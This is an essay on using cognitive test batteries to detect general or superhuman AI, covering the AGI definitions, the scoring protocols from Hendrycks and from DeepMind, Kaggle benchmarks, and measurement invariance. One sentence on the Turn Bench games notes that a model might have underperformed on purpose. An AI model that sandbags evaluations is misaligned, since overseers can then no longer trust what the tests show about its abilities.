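# Can batteries of cognitive tests detect general or superhuman AI?

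## What a test battery is asked to detect

A cognitive test battery is a set of tests, each of a different mental capacity, that a psychologist uses to assess what a person can do. Schools, clinics and employers have used such batteries for about a century. AI researchers have adopted the method, testing systems on coding, science, general knowledge and so on, and publishing either a profile of the results or a single number. Some of them hope that a good enough battery would show when a system has become generally intelligent, or when it has surpassed people.

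An item is one question or task, with a rule for scoring the answer. A battery is a set of tests made of such items, all given to the same subject. Performance is what the subject did on the items, and ability is the underlying property inferred from it. For example, if a subject solves fourteen of twenty logic puzzles, a tester might infer from that performance that the subject is good at reasoning. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe the human intelligence test in similar terms. People work through a battery, the tester treats the score as a sign of a trait such as general cognitive ability, and an employer may then use the score to choose among candidates. A benchmark, the AI field's term for a standard test with comparable scores, is used in the same way to assess models.

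Generality is how widely an ability extends across kinds of task, as distinct from how well a system performs on any one of them. Superhuman means better than the best people at a stated task or capacity, so a system can be superhuman without being general.

One battery already in use is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models. Its fifth version combines nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science, and a "general" group that covers hard academic questions and factual recall. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a battery closer to the ones psychologists use. Researchers would test a system on ten cognitive faculties, give the same tasks to a large sample of adults under the same conditions, and plot where the system falls among those adults on each faculty.

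"AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 article on military technologies for systems that would rival the human brain and could be used in operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg came up with it independently when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a book title. (Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, dates this to "2002 or so"; Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, say 2001.) The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already defined "superintelligence" in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. His definition combines a claim about level of ability with a claim about breadth, and a tester has to separate the two.

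### Breadth, height, and what nobody listed

A battery might serve to detect breadth across tasks, a level above people, or an ability that its designers never put on their list.

The best-known attempt to separate breadth from level of performance is a grid by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. Its rows are levels of performance: at or above the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, then the 90th, then the 99th, then better than every human. Its columns are "narrow" and "general", and a general system earns a level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the grid treats generality as a yes-or-no matter, and proposed five grades of breadth instead. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal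 of AI research* (2025) includes another proposal in its collection of definitions, which uses two measures: how the tasks an agent can solve are distributed, and the level of difficulty it reaches on average.

Three cases show that each target can turn up without the other two.

A chess engine such as Stockfish plays better than any person alive, and Morris and colleagues duly put it in the superhuman row and the narrow column. It can't summarise a letter or plan a dinner. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) uses the Go program AlphaGo to make the same point, as superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. (The latest version of the grid has AlphaGo one row lower, so even the textbook case depends somewhat on who does the rating.)

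An average adult is far more general than Stockfish. She can follow an argument, read a timetable, learn a card game and notice that a friend is upset, though she isn't the best in the world at any of these. Generality is a matter of degree, and one can reasonably object to calling her general because many tasks that are trivial for a machine are beyond most people. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) imagines a company whose new "human-level" AI can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, and whose engineers explain that most people can't either.

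Suppose a system can judge from wording alone whether the same person wrote two anonymous letters. It does this about as well as an attentive reader but does everything else badly, and the battery's designers never thought to test for it. This ability is missing from the battery, but it is neither broad nor superhuman.

| | Broad? | Above the best people? | Outside the designers' list? |
|---|---|---|---|
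| Chess engine | No | Yes, at chess | No, if the battery includes chess |
| Average adult | Yes | No | No, if the list covers ordinary human abilities |
| Letter-comparing system | No | No | Yes |

Whether an ability counts as unfamiliar, in the last column, depends on what is on the list. If a letter-comparison test were added, the ability would stop being unfamiliar, even though the system had not changed. Morris and colleagues point out that a system with a skill no human has would outperform all humans at it, so some unlisted abilities would also be superhuman more or less by default. They mention decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals.

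To call a system superintelligent is to make a claim about both the range of tasks it can do and how well it does them, and some definitions set the required level very high. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and defines artificial superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Such a group would include at least tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Bostrom compared superintelligence with the best individual human brains. A battery built to detect superintelligence by one of these two standards would not necessarily detect it by the other.

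The leading systems at the end of November 2026 are very capable in many fields, but unevenly so. Genewein and colleagues judge current models "already superhuman in many respects" but not yet general enough. The feats they list include a proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and draft patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at 65, up from a top score of 58 in late October, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports Anthropic's own figure of 74.2% for Fable 5.2, with the help of tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Yet the best model scored only 12% at the 2 November launch of the benchmark in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which has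 tasks from chip design, law, biology and eight other fields. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead on that benchmark later in the month but was bad at software engineering, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement, but a battery of hard problems could easily leave out the ability to understand what a user wants.

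### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A battery used to decide whether a system has some ability works like a medical test. It can give a false positive, indicating an ability the system lacks, or a false negative, missing an ability the system has. Sensitivity is the share of systems with the ability that the battery correctly identifies as having it, and specificity is the share of systems without the ability that it correctly identifies as lacking it.

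Suppose testers examine 200 systems, and 20 of them really have the ability. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Has the ability | Lacks the ability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery finds the ability | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Battery does not find it | 2 | 162 | 164 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The test correctly identifies 18 of the 20 systems that have the ability (90% sensitivity) and 162 of the 180 that lack it (90% specificity). Half of its 36 positive verdicts are still false, because the systems without the ability outnumber the others nine to one. If only 2 of the 200 systems had the ability, the same error rates would leave about one positive verdict in twelve correct. So when an ability is new and rare, the first reports of detecting it deserve more suspicion than the quality of the test alone would suggest.

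Raising the pass mark reduces false positives, where a system passes without having the ability being tested, but increases false negatives, where a system has the ability but fails. The best pass mark depends on how the result will be used. False positives are worse for a buyer who wants a system for varied office work, while false negatives are worse for an inspector looking for a dangerous ability.

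Filling in the table also requires knowing, by some means other than the battery, which systems have the ability. A doctor can check a scan against a biopsy, but no comparable check exists for general intelligence. Morris and colleagues mark superintelligence "not yet achieved" in their grid, so its left-hand column in the table would be empty. Testers could estimate specificity from systems that everyone agrees fall short, but sensitivity would be undefined (zero divided by zero), so they would not know how often the battery misses a superintelligent system.

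It is also easier to show that a system lacks breadth than to show that it has it. Morris and colleagues observe that testers can deny a system the title of AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't, but to grant it they would have to cover a set of tasks that nobody can list in full. They propose a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. They expect the pass mark to be very high but below 100%, decline to name a figure, and argue that at some point the undiscovered failures become too specialised or atypical to matter in practice. That seems fair if the question is whether the system is useful across a wide range of work, but it is less reassuring if the failures cluster in an area no tester thought to check.

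A failed task is not conclusive either. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 at the 90th-percentile level, but suspect that most users get only middling pictures from it because good prompts are hard to write. A tester who wrote poor prompts would record a false negative. If the battery has no item for an ability, as with the letter-comparing system, it gives no result for that ability, and a false negative arises only if someone takes the missing result to mean that the system lacks the ability.

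### From scored items to a verdict

A tester makes several inferences to get from marked answers to the claim that a system is generally intelligent. The tester scores items, treats the scores as measures of abilities, combines the abilities into a profile or a total, and extends the result to tasks and levels that the battery didn't cover. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general pattern as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements M on a set of models F support an inference I only when combined with assumptions A. Each assumption needs its own evidence. They take this approach from the educational measurement theorist Michael Kane, who treated validity as a property of the interpretation of a score.

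What a test battery can detect depends first on how it is scored. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) gives the example of a task whose output is both a script and the state in which the script leaves a computer system. If the scoring rule checks only that the script runs, the score is no evidence about the state of the system afterwards.

Inferring an ability from a test score takes two steps that are easily confused. The first, more modest step is from performance on the test items to performance on further items of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out sufficient conditions for it: the test data are independent of the models (so no training on the test), the items are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. The average error on the test is then a sound estimate of the average error on the whole population of such items. The second step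 is to the capacity named by the test, such as reasoning, and these conditions don't show that the items call on it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, lists rival descriptions that fit the same good marks on a legal test equally well: general legal reasoning, answering questions about a text that the tester supplies, and recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. These descriptions imply different performance when a client wants a memo that depends on finding current case law.

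Combining abilities into one score requires deciding which strengths can offset which weaknesses. If the Artificial Analysis index is a plain weighted sum, one model can score ten points lower than another on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test with a weight of 15%, and fifteen points higher on the academic questions, which carry 10%, and still have the same total. A buyer of coding software would not consider the two models interchangeable. The profile that Burnell and colleagues favour shows the weakness but gives no single answer. Data are needed to determine whether a total reflects anything beyond its parts, such as a general factor (one statistical variable behind much of the variation in all the scores).

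The boldest step is to infer from a system's test results how it will do on untested tasks. Reynolds borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who noticed that any set of observations fits incompatible predictions about the next case. Passes in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning fit the hypothesis of a general capability, but also the hypothesis that the system does well when the interface is familiar, the task is short, or the training data overlapped with the test. Changing the interface or lengthening the tasks might help to choose between these hypotheses, but adding a fifth subject with the same interface and equally short tasks doesn't. Inferring superhuman ability raises a separate problem. A system in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the human sample, but Burnell and colleagues concede that a practical sample is unlikely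 to capture the full scope of human capabilities, and they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

Reynolds argues that good grounds for one of these inferences and good grounds for the next do not automatically give good grounds for the two in sequence, and writes this as Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁). The problem is that different people study different things under the same name. For example, one team tests a bare model on legal questions with the relevant text supplied, while another counts the errors left in memos after lawyers have corrected the drafts of a product built on that model. Both teams study "legal work" and both may be right, but the first team's score may still not predict how many errors the second team will find.

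## Dividing intelligence into capacities and writing tests for them

Anyone building a battery must first list the capacities to test. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind list ten "faculties". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists ten "domains". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published nine AI Capability Indicators in 2025. The lists partly overlap, and the evidence behind them differs.

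### Where the lists come from

Hendrycks and colleagues took their domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory arranges human mental abilities in layers. One layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems or visual processing. Below each of these are narrow abilities, such as induction or spatial scanning. Psychologists developed the theory mostly through factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining the correlations among many test scores by a few hidden variables, or factors.

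In an invented example, a thousand adults take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, picture puzzles and number series. Vocabulary and general knowledge correlate at 0.6, as do picture puzzles and number series, but each test in one pair correlates at only 0.3 with each test in the other. If a single factor explained all these correlations, the product of the two within-pair correlations would equal the product of two cross-pair ones, but the first is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the second is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Two factors, one for each pair, fit exactly if each test correlates at about 0.77 with its own factor and the factors correlate with each other at 0.5. The predicted correlation is then 0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.6 within a pair and 0.77 × 0.5 × 0.77 ≈ 0.3 across pairs.

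Factor analysis sorts the tests into groups, but a psychologist has to look at the tests and decide that the first factor is acquired knowledge and the second is reasoning about unfamiliar material. Cattell called these crystallised and fluid ability. Carroll reanalysed more than 400 sets of test scores in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) and repeatedly found broadly similar groupings. He put a single general ability at the top of his hierarchy, while Horn denied that there was one.

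Hendrycks and colleagues call the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. They report that almost all the major tests that clinicians give to one person at a time came to follow it, openly or implicitly, around the turn of the century. Their coauthor Kevin McGrew is one of the theory's main developers, though they refer readers to a 2019 critique by Canivez and Youngstrom.

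The evidence comes from differences between people. An ability that all adults have to the same degree produces no correlations and therefore no factor. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues include a sample question about what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Nearly every adult would get it right, so factor analysis of adults' scores could not show that the ability it tests matters, though it may still be a good question for a machine. Whether human groupings of abilities also hold among machines is a separate question of measurement invariance.

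Burnell and colleagues drew on a wider range of evidence, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models of thinking, and studies of patients. A patient who loses one ability but keeps another can reveal a division that correlations among healthy people might hide. For example, Burnell and colleagues separate low-level vision (detecting edges and colours) from high-level vision (recognising objects) because research on people has found that one can be impaired without the other. Eight of their ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and suppressing habits). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several basic faculties. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that these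 ten faculties capture what a general system needs.

The OECD's nine scales cover language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, and the top level represents full human ability. Experts placed the systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Policymakers can read the scales quickly, but five levels are too few to show small differences between systems.

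| | Burnell and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Split between perception and generation | Reading and writing; speech is under hearing | One scale |
| Social ability | One faculty | Spread over knowledge, vision and reasoning | One scale |
| Speed | Recorded alongside the faculties | One domain | No scale |
| Bodily movement | Part of generation | Left out | Two scales |
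| Decision making | No separate heading | No separate heading | No separate heading |

These choices affect the result. Speed counts for 10 of the 100 points in the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, lost seven of those 10. Burnell and colleagues do not count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they would still record response times on every test.

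### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They give each domain 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people believe), 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. One theory-of-mind question describes a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside. Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier, and the test-taker has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould.

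GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation. GPT-4, from 2023, scored zero on all five. The adaptation test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting task, in which the subject must work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
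| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total is a share of the available marks, so 57% doesn't mean that GPT-5 outperformed 57% of adults. Full marks would represent a highly proficient person who had mastered every tested domain, a higher standard than a college degree. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total. (Whether averaging domain scores makes sense at all is a separate problem.)

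Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but they don't supply a fixed set of questions. This protects the battery against developers who would train on them. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. Different graders may reach different totals, so a rise in score from 57 to 61 might come from a new grader rather than a better model.

Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website in August 2026. The 57% score is therefore more than a year old and doesn't show how the leading systems of late 2026 would score. The zero for memory storage in particular may not apply to newer products.

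To test memory storage, a grader might mention a grocery list one day and ask for it on another. A product could pass by saving notes to a file and searching them later. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Their main examples are a very large context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) used in place of lasting memory, and web search used in place of accurate recall. They argue that relying on a large context window takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information, and that web search can't replace a memory of the system's own experiences.

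Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it accomplishes, whatever the mechanism, and would test the whole system with its built-in tools, so the note-taking product could pass. Testers could resolve much of this disagreement by lengthening the delay and adding more material, because a workaround that breaks down at scale would then start to fail.

### DeepMind's protocol, step by step

Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage procedure. The first stage tests the system, and it requires several tasks for each faculty. Each task should target one ability, so that a failure points to a specific weakness. The questions should be held out, meaning kept private so that no developer can train a system on them. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in difficulty and include some that people find easy and machines find hard. They should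 also vary in format, because both people and machines can do unusually well or badly on one format. If a system answers multiple-choice logic questions correctly but fails the same questions when it has to write out an answer, its multiple-choice score overstates its ability.

The adults who take the tests in the second stage get the same instructions, response format and tools as the system. Burnell and colleagues want the sample to be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school degree. They reason that real work draws on knowledge people acquire by adulthood, often through schooling. Hendrycks and colleagues use a highly proficient person as their standard, so a system could beat the median adult in this sample on every faculty and still fall well short of full marks on their battery.

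In the third stage, researchers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. If it beats 410 of 500 adults on attention, it is at the 82nd percentile for that faculty. With a sample of that size, the sampling error is about 3.4 points in either direction (twice the square root of 0.82 × 0.18 / 500). Burnell and colleagues identify other sources of uncertainty: a badly worded task gives misleading results, a task may not isolate the faculty it is supposed to test, and the same system can give very different answers to the same question on repeated attempts.

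Each person and each system first needs one score per faculty. The simplest method is to combine the scores on the separate tasks. Burnell and colleagues also suggest item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the subjects together. Two subjects with the same number of correct answers can then receive different ability estimates if one solved harder questions.

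Tools complicate the first two stages. If a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events would measure its ability to search instead. Burnell and colleagues compare the problem to deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when someone hands her a calculator. They offer no general rule and say researchers must consider the issue separately for each test. At a minimum, people should have the same tools as the machine. That makes the comparison fair, but if both can search, the test would still not measure memory.

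### What the Kaggle competition produced

According to Burnell and colleagues, good tests already exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but there are large gaps in the tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. In March 2026 they therefore announced a competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, for tests of these four capacities and of executive functions. Entrants had a month to build their tests and try them on leading models. The $200,000 prize fund was split into $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every category and $25,000 for each of four grand prizes. One entrant's account, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), explains the motive: general benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has solved a new problem or matched it to something in its training data.

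Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026) announced that two of the company's employees, Arjun Thilak R. and Ramkumar M. V., had won a grand prize for GAUGE, a metacognition test. GAUGE measures how well a model judges its own confidence, whether it changes its behaviour when it is unsure, and whether the two are connected. For example, a model might report 40% confidence in an answer but give it anyway when it could have abstained. The researchers tested eight models on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge.

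*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes betting as another way to find out how confident a model is. Suppose a correct answer wins one point, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining scores zero. With confidence p, answering is worth p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.75. If a model answers, its confidence is therefore above 75%, assuming it maximizes its expected score. That is a big assumption, since a model may answer simply because its developers trained it to be helpful.

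The blogger behind that essay and a partner won a category prize for Turn Bench, a set of simple games that test executive functions. In the Farm Games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm to produce them, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then decided that it had to finish what it had started. In the Battle Games, the player has to discover which creatures do well against which opponents. Qwen3-30B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, found an ideal match-up on its third turn but then used more turns to confirm that the alternatives were worse. It committed only around turn 13, when the game was about to reverse the match-ups.

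*Designing Games for LLMs* gives rules that are sensible for any battery: a game should have a simple set-up and a clear winning strategy that corresponds to the ability under test. In the Farm Games, a model wins as soon as it switches correctly to the new goal, so the score measures whether it decides to switch but not whether it would have followed through. The creator says that models which switched correctly almost always went on to win.

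Only five people tried the Battle Games. They found them trivial, which suggests that the games are easy for people, but five people are far from the representative sample in DeepMind's protocol. The creator also can't rule out that a model underperformed on purpose, and concedes that Turn Bench doesn't closely resemble real work and hasn't been shown to give stable results when the prompt changes.

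Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked on the same gaps in *AwarenessBench*, which tested 18 models on metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness, using 14,381 test samples. All the models beat random guessing, which is a low bar, and more advanced models did better. But progress in language modelling or reasoning didn't always bring progress on these tests, which supports testing such abilities separately. In late November, Kelly (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, announced two follow-ups from Google, a 544-prompt test of reliability and another Kaggle competition.

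### Three tests worked through

People's lists of mental abilities often include language understanding, problem solving and decision making. The tests below, one for each ability, are illustrations with invented numbers. They show how many conditions must hold before a score measures the ability the test is named after.

A test of language understanding should isolate the ability to get meaning from text, and prior knowledge should be of no help. A designer could write 100 pairs of sentences about invented people, in which a small change of wording reverses the answer to a question. One pair is "Mara lent Tovin the boat after he had mended it" and "Mara lent Tovin the boat so that he could mend it". The question for both is whether Tovin had already mended the boat when Mara lent it to him. The subject sees the two sentences at different times and earns a point only by answering correctly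 both times. Someone who always says yes earns nothing, and someone who tosses a coin gets 25 pairs right on average. If P is the number of pairs right, the score is

(P − 25) / (100 − 25),

so 70 pairs give a score of 0.6. The subject also needs to know the vocabulary, follow the instructions and reason a little about the order of events. A few items with the same vocabulary and a simpler structure would show whether unfamiliar words were the obstacle. There is one difference between people and machines that the design can't remove. A person has to read the sentence by eye, whereas a language model receives the text directly. Burnell and colleagues regard this as an easier version of reading, and would expect a generally intelligent system to understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

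Hendrycks and colleagues' problem-solving items include one about planning a 14-day trip with 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik. The traveller must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and the only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities. The answer is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10, and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. The stays add up to 16 days, so the solver has to realise that a day with a flight counts towards both cities. A subject that reads the question differently will fail the item even if it plans well.

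A staff-rostering task allows a more graded score. The subject receives a café's list of workers, shifts and rules, along with 40 preferences about who works when, and tries to satisfy as many preferences as possible without breaking a rule. An optimisation program shows that the best legal roster satisfies 35. Assigning workers to shifts in alphabetical order satisfies 20. A subject whose roster satisfies 32 scores (32 − 20) / (35 − 20) = 0.8, and a roster that breaks a rule scores zero. The tester can generate a new café for every subject, so nobody can have memorised the answer.

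The roster test is meant to isolate the search for a good plan under constraints, but the subject also has to read the rules and keep track of a half-finished roster. The tester should first show some completed rosters and ask which of them break a rule. If the subject can't tell, it hasn't understood the task, and a low score is weak evidence of poor problem solving. If the system can run code, it may call an optimisation program, and the test then measures how well it translates the café's rules into code. The tester has to let people do the same or forbid it for both.

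Decision making can be tested with two slot machines. One pays out with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and the subject has 100 plays without knowing which is which. A player who chooses at random expects 50 wins, and one who always picks the better machine expects 60. If W is the number of wins, the rescaled score is

(W − 50) / (60 − 50),

so 57 wins give 0.7. The score can be negative, and a lucky player can go above 1.

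| Strategy | Expected wins | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Always the worse machine | 40 | −1 |
| Random choice | 50 | 0 |
| Try each machine 10 times, then keep to the one with more wins | 55.0 | 0.50 |
| Always play the machine that the results so far favour | 57.7 | 0.77 |
| Always the better machine | 60 | 1 |

The player in the fourth row knows the two probabilities but not which machine has which. A win adds a point to the machine played, and a loss adds a point to the other. The player always chooses the machine with more points, tossing a coin if they are tied. No strategy does better on average with the same information, because playing either machine is equally informative, so there is never a reason to play the one that is behind. A perfect decision maker would therefore average 0.77. A tester who treated 1 as the score for perfect judgement would be expecting the subject to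 use knowledge it didn't have.

The other difficulty is that scores depend partly on luck. Even for someone who always picks the better machine, the number of wins in 100 plays has a standard deviation of 4.9, or 0.49 on the rescaled score, so one game provides almost no evidence. Averaging over 100 games, with the better machine assigned afresh each time, reduces the error for that player to about 0.05. The tester could also ignore the payouts and count the number of times, n, that the subject chose the better machine. The score n/50 − 1 has the same expected value but removes the luck of the payouts.

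The slot machines test the ability to balance trying things out against using what one has learned. They also require memory for past results, though a running tally on the screen would reduce that demand. Many language models will have been trained on descriptions of this problem, which textbooks call the two-armed bandit, so the tester might present it as a choice between two fishing spots. The task covers only one kind of decision, and someone could score well on it but still be bad at choosing between job offers, where the outcomes are hard to compare and there aren't 100 tries to learn from.

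### What the designers say is missing

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their list of capacities isn't exhaustive. They leave out bodily skills, their examples are in English and reflect particular cultures, and their knowledge questions cover only some subjects. They weight the capacities equally, which is one of several reasonable choices.

Burnell and colleagues leave touch and smell for a later version. They have no separate faculty for creativity, because people disagree about how to define it and about whether a new idea is good. They would test related abilities instead, such as switching between ways of thinking. Their ten faculties also leave out a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks, even though those tendencies affect how it behaves in use. They say researchers still have to show how weakness in a given faculty affects real-world performance.

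Burnell and colleagues based their list on human abilities, and they acknowledge that this could mislead. Some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines, and AI systems are likely to have cognitive processes that people lack. For example, they note that some systems can already perceive a scene through LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, or generate images directly. They expect more such capabilities to appear, and leave the question of how to identify them for future versions of the list.

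## Whether tests made for people measure the same thing in machines

In 2003 a program of about 960 lines took twelve IQ tests and scored 96.27 on average, close to the human average of 100. It was an undergraduate project at Monash University in Australia. As Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, explain, the program looks for keywords such as "number" and "sequence" to identify the type of question, then applies a rule for that type. Given a series of numbers, it checks for a few common patterns, such as adding or multiplying by the same amount each time, and continues the one that fits. Given "wi..nt" and asked for two letters that complete the first word and begin the second, it searches a word list. ("De" works, for "wide" and "dent".)

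The program had no method for many other common types of question, including odd-one-out questions and grids of numbers. It couldn't take picture questions, so Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score from guessing, which is 1/n of a mark for a question with n possible answers. They also reformatted most of the questions before entering them. The program's scores ranged from 59 to 112.5. It averaged about 105 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but scored around 60 on two tests from other sources. It did well on tests that were mostly about mathematics and patterns, and badly on tests that required general knowledge or an understanding of language.

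Few people would conclude that this program was nearly as intelligent as an average adult. People who are good at continuing number series tend to be good at many other kinds of reasoning, so a psychologist can learn a lot from a few series. The program could do almost nothing except continue the series. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, say the experiment was meant to show that conventional IQ tests don't suit machines. They also warn against repairing the tests by keeping only the questions that machines currently fail. Such a test would separate people from the machines of its time, as the distorted letters in a CAPTCHA do, but its designers would have to replace it whenever machines improved.

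Construct validity is how well a test measures the capacity, or "construct", it is supposed to measure. It depends on who takes the test as well as on the questions, so evidence that a test is valid for adults doesn't show that it is valid for a computer program.

### Equal ability, unequal scores

Psychologists often describe the relation between a score and an ability with a simple equation:

X = α + λξ + ε

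X is the subject's score on an item or a test, and ξ (xi) is the subject's ability, which nobody can observe directly. The intercept α is the expected score of a subject whose ability is zero on the chosen scale, where zero might be the human average. The loading λ is how many points the expected score rises for each extra unit of ability. ε, which averages zero, is everything else that affects the score, such as luck or a misread question.

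Suppose a reasoning test has α = 50 for both people and language models, but the loading λ is 10 for people and only 4 for models. The loading might be lower for models because they answer many questions from memory, so their reasoning ability affects their scores less. A tester who knows only the human values will estimate a model's ability from its score X as (X − 50)/10.

| True ability ξ | Person's expected score | Model's expected score | Ability the tester infers for the model |
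|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 30 | 42 | −0.8 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 70 | 58 | 0.8 |

A person and a model with the same high ability of 2 score 70 and 58 respectively, so the tester wrongly concludes that the model is a much weaker reasoner. At low ability, the tester makes the opposite error. In the middle row, the scores are identical even though the test works differently for people and models, so similar average scores are poor evidence that a test measures the same thing in both groups.

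The intercept can differ too. If models have λ = 10, as people do, but α = 62 because some of the answers were in their training data, then a model with an ability of 0.8 will score 70, the same as a person with an ability of 2.

The psychometrician William Meredith stated in 1993 the condition that rules out all of these errors. A test has measurement invariance if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

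for every group g and every level of ability y, where F is the distribution of scores. In other words, once a tester knows a subject's ability, learning that the subject is a machine gives no further information about its likely score. The condition covers the whole distribution, so a test also fails it if two groups of equal ability have the same average but one group's scores are more erratic. A weaker version requires only equal loadings. A ten-point gap between two models then means the same as a ten-point gap between two people, but a model's score still can't be compared directly with a person's, because the intercepts may differ.

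Nobody can observe ξ, so psychologists check for invariance by applying factor analysis to each group's answers and seeing whether the estimated loadings and intercepts agree. This requires a sample from each group, and it isn't clear what a representative sample of machines would be. Thousands of language models are available, but many are modified copies of a few originals. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo think even the notion of an average machine is ridiculous, because a programmer can make a machine behave in almost any way, including failing the easy items and passing the hard ones.

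### The case for abandoning human tests

In the position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025, revised May 2026), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat an AI system's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human trait. They compare giving an AI system such a test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor might display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

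Psychologists fit a test's measurement model to a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue that its loadings may be wrong for a language model, which isn't a member of that population. They also argue that the trait itself may not carry over, because psychologists derived their list of personality traits by studying how people differ in thinking, feeling and behaviour, and language models may differ from one another in other ways. They conclude that researchers should develop tests around traits that distinguish AI systems, and demonstrate invariance before interpreting any score as they would a person's.

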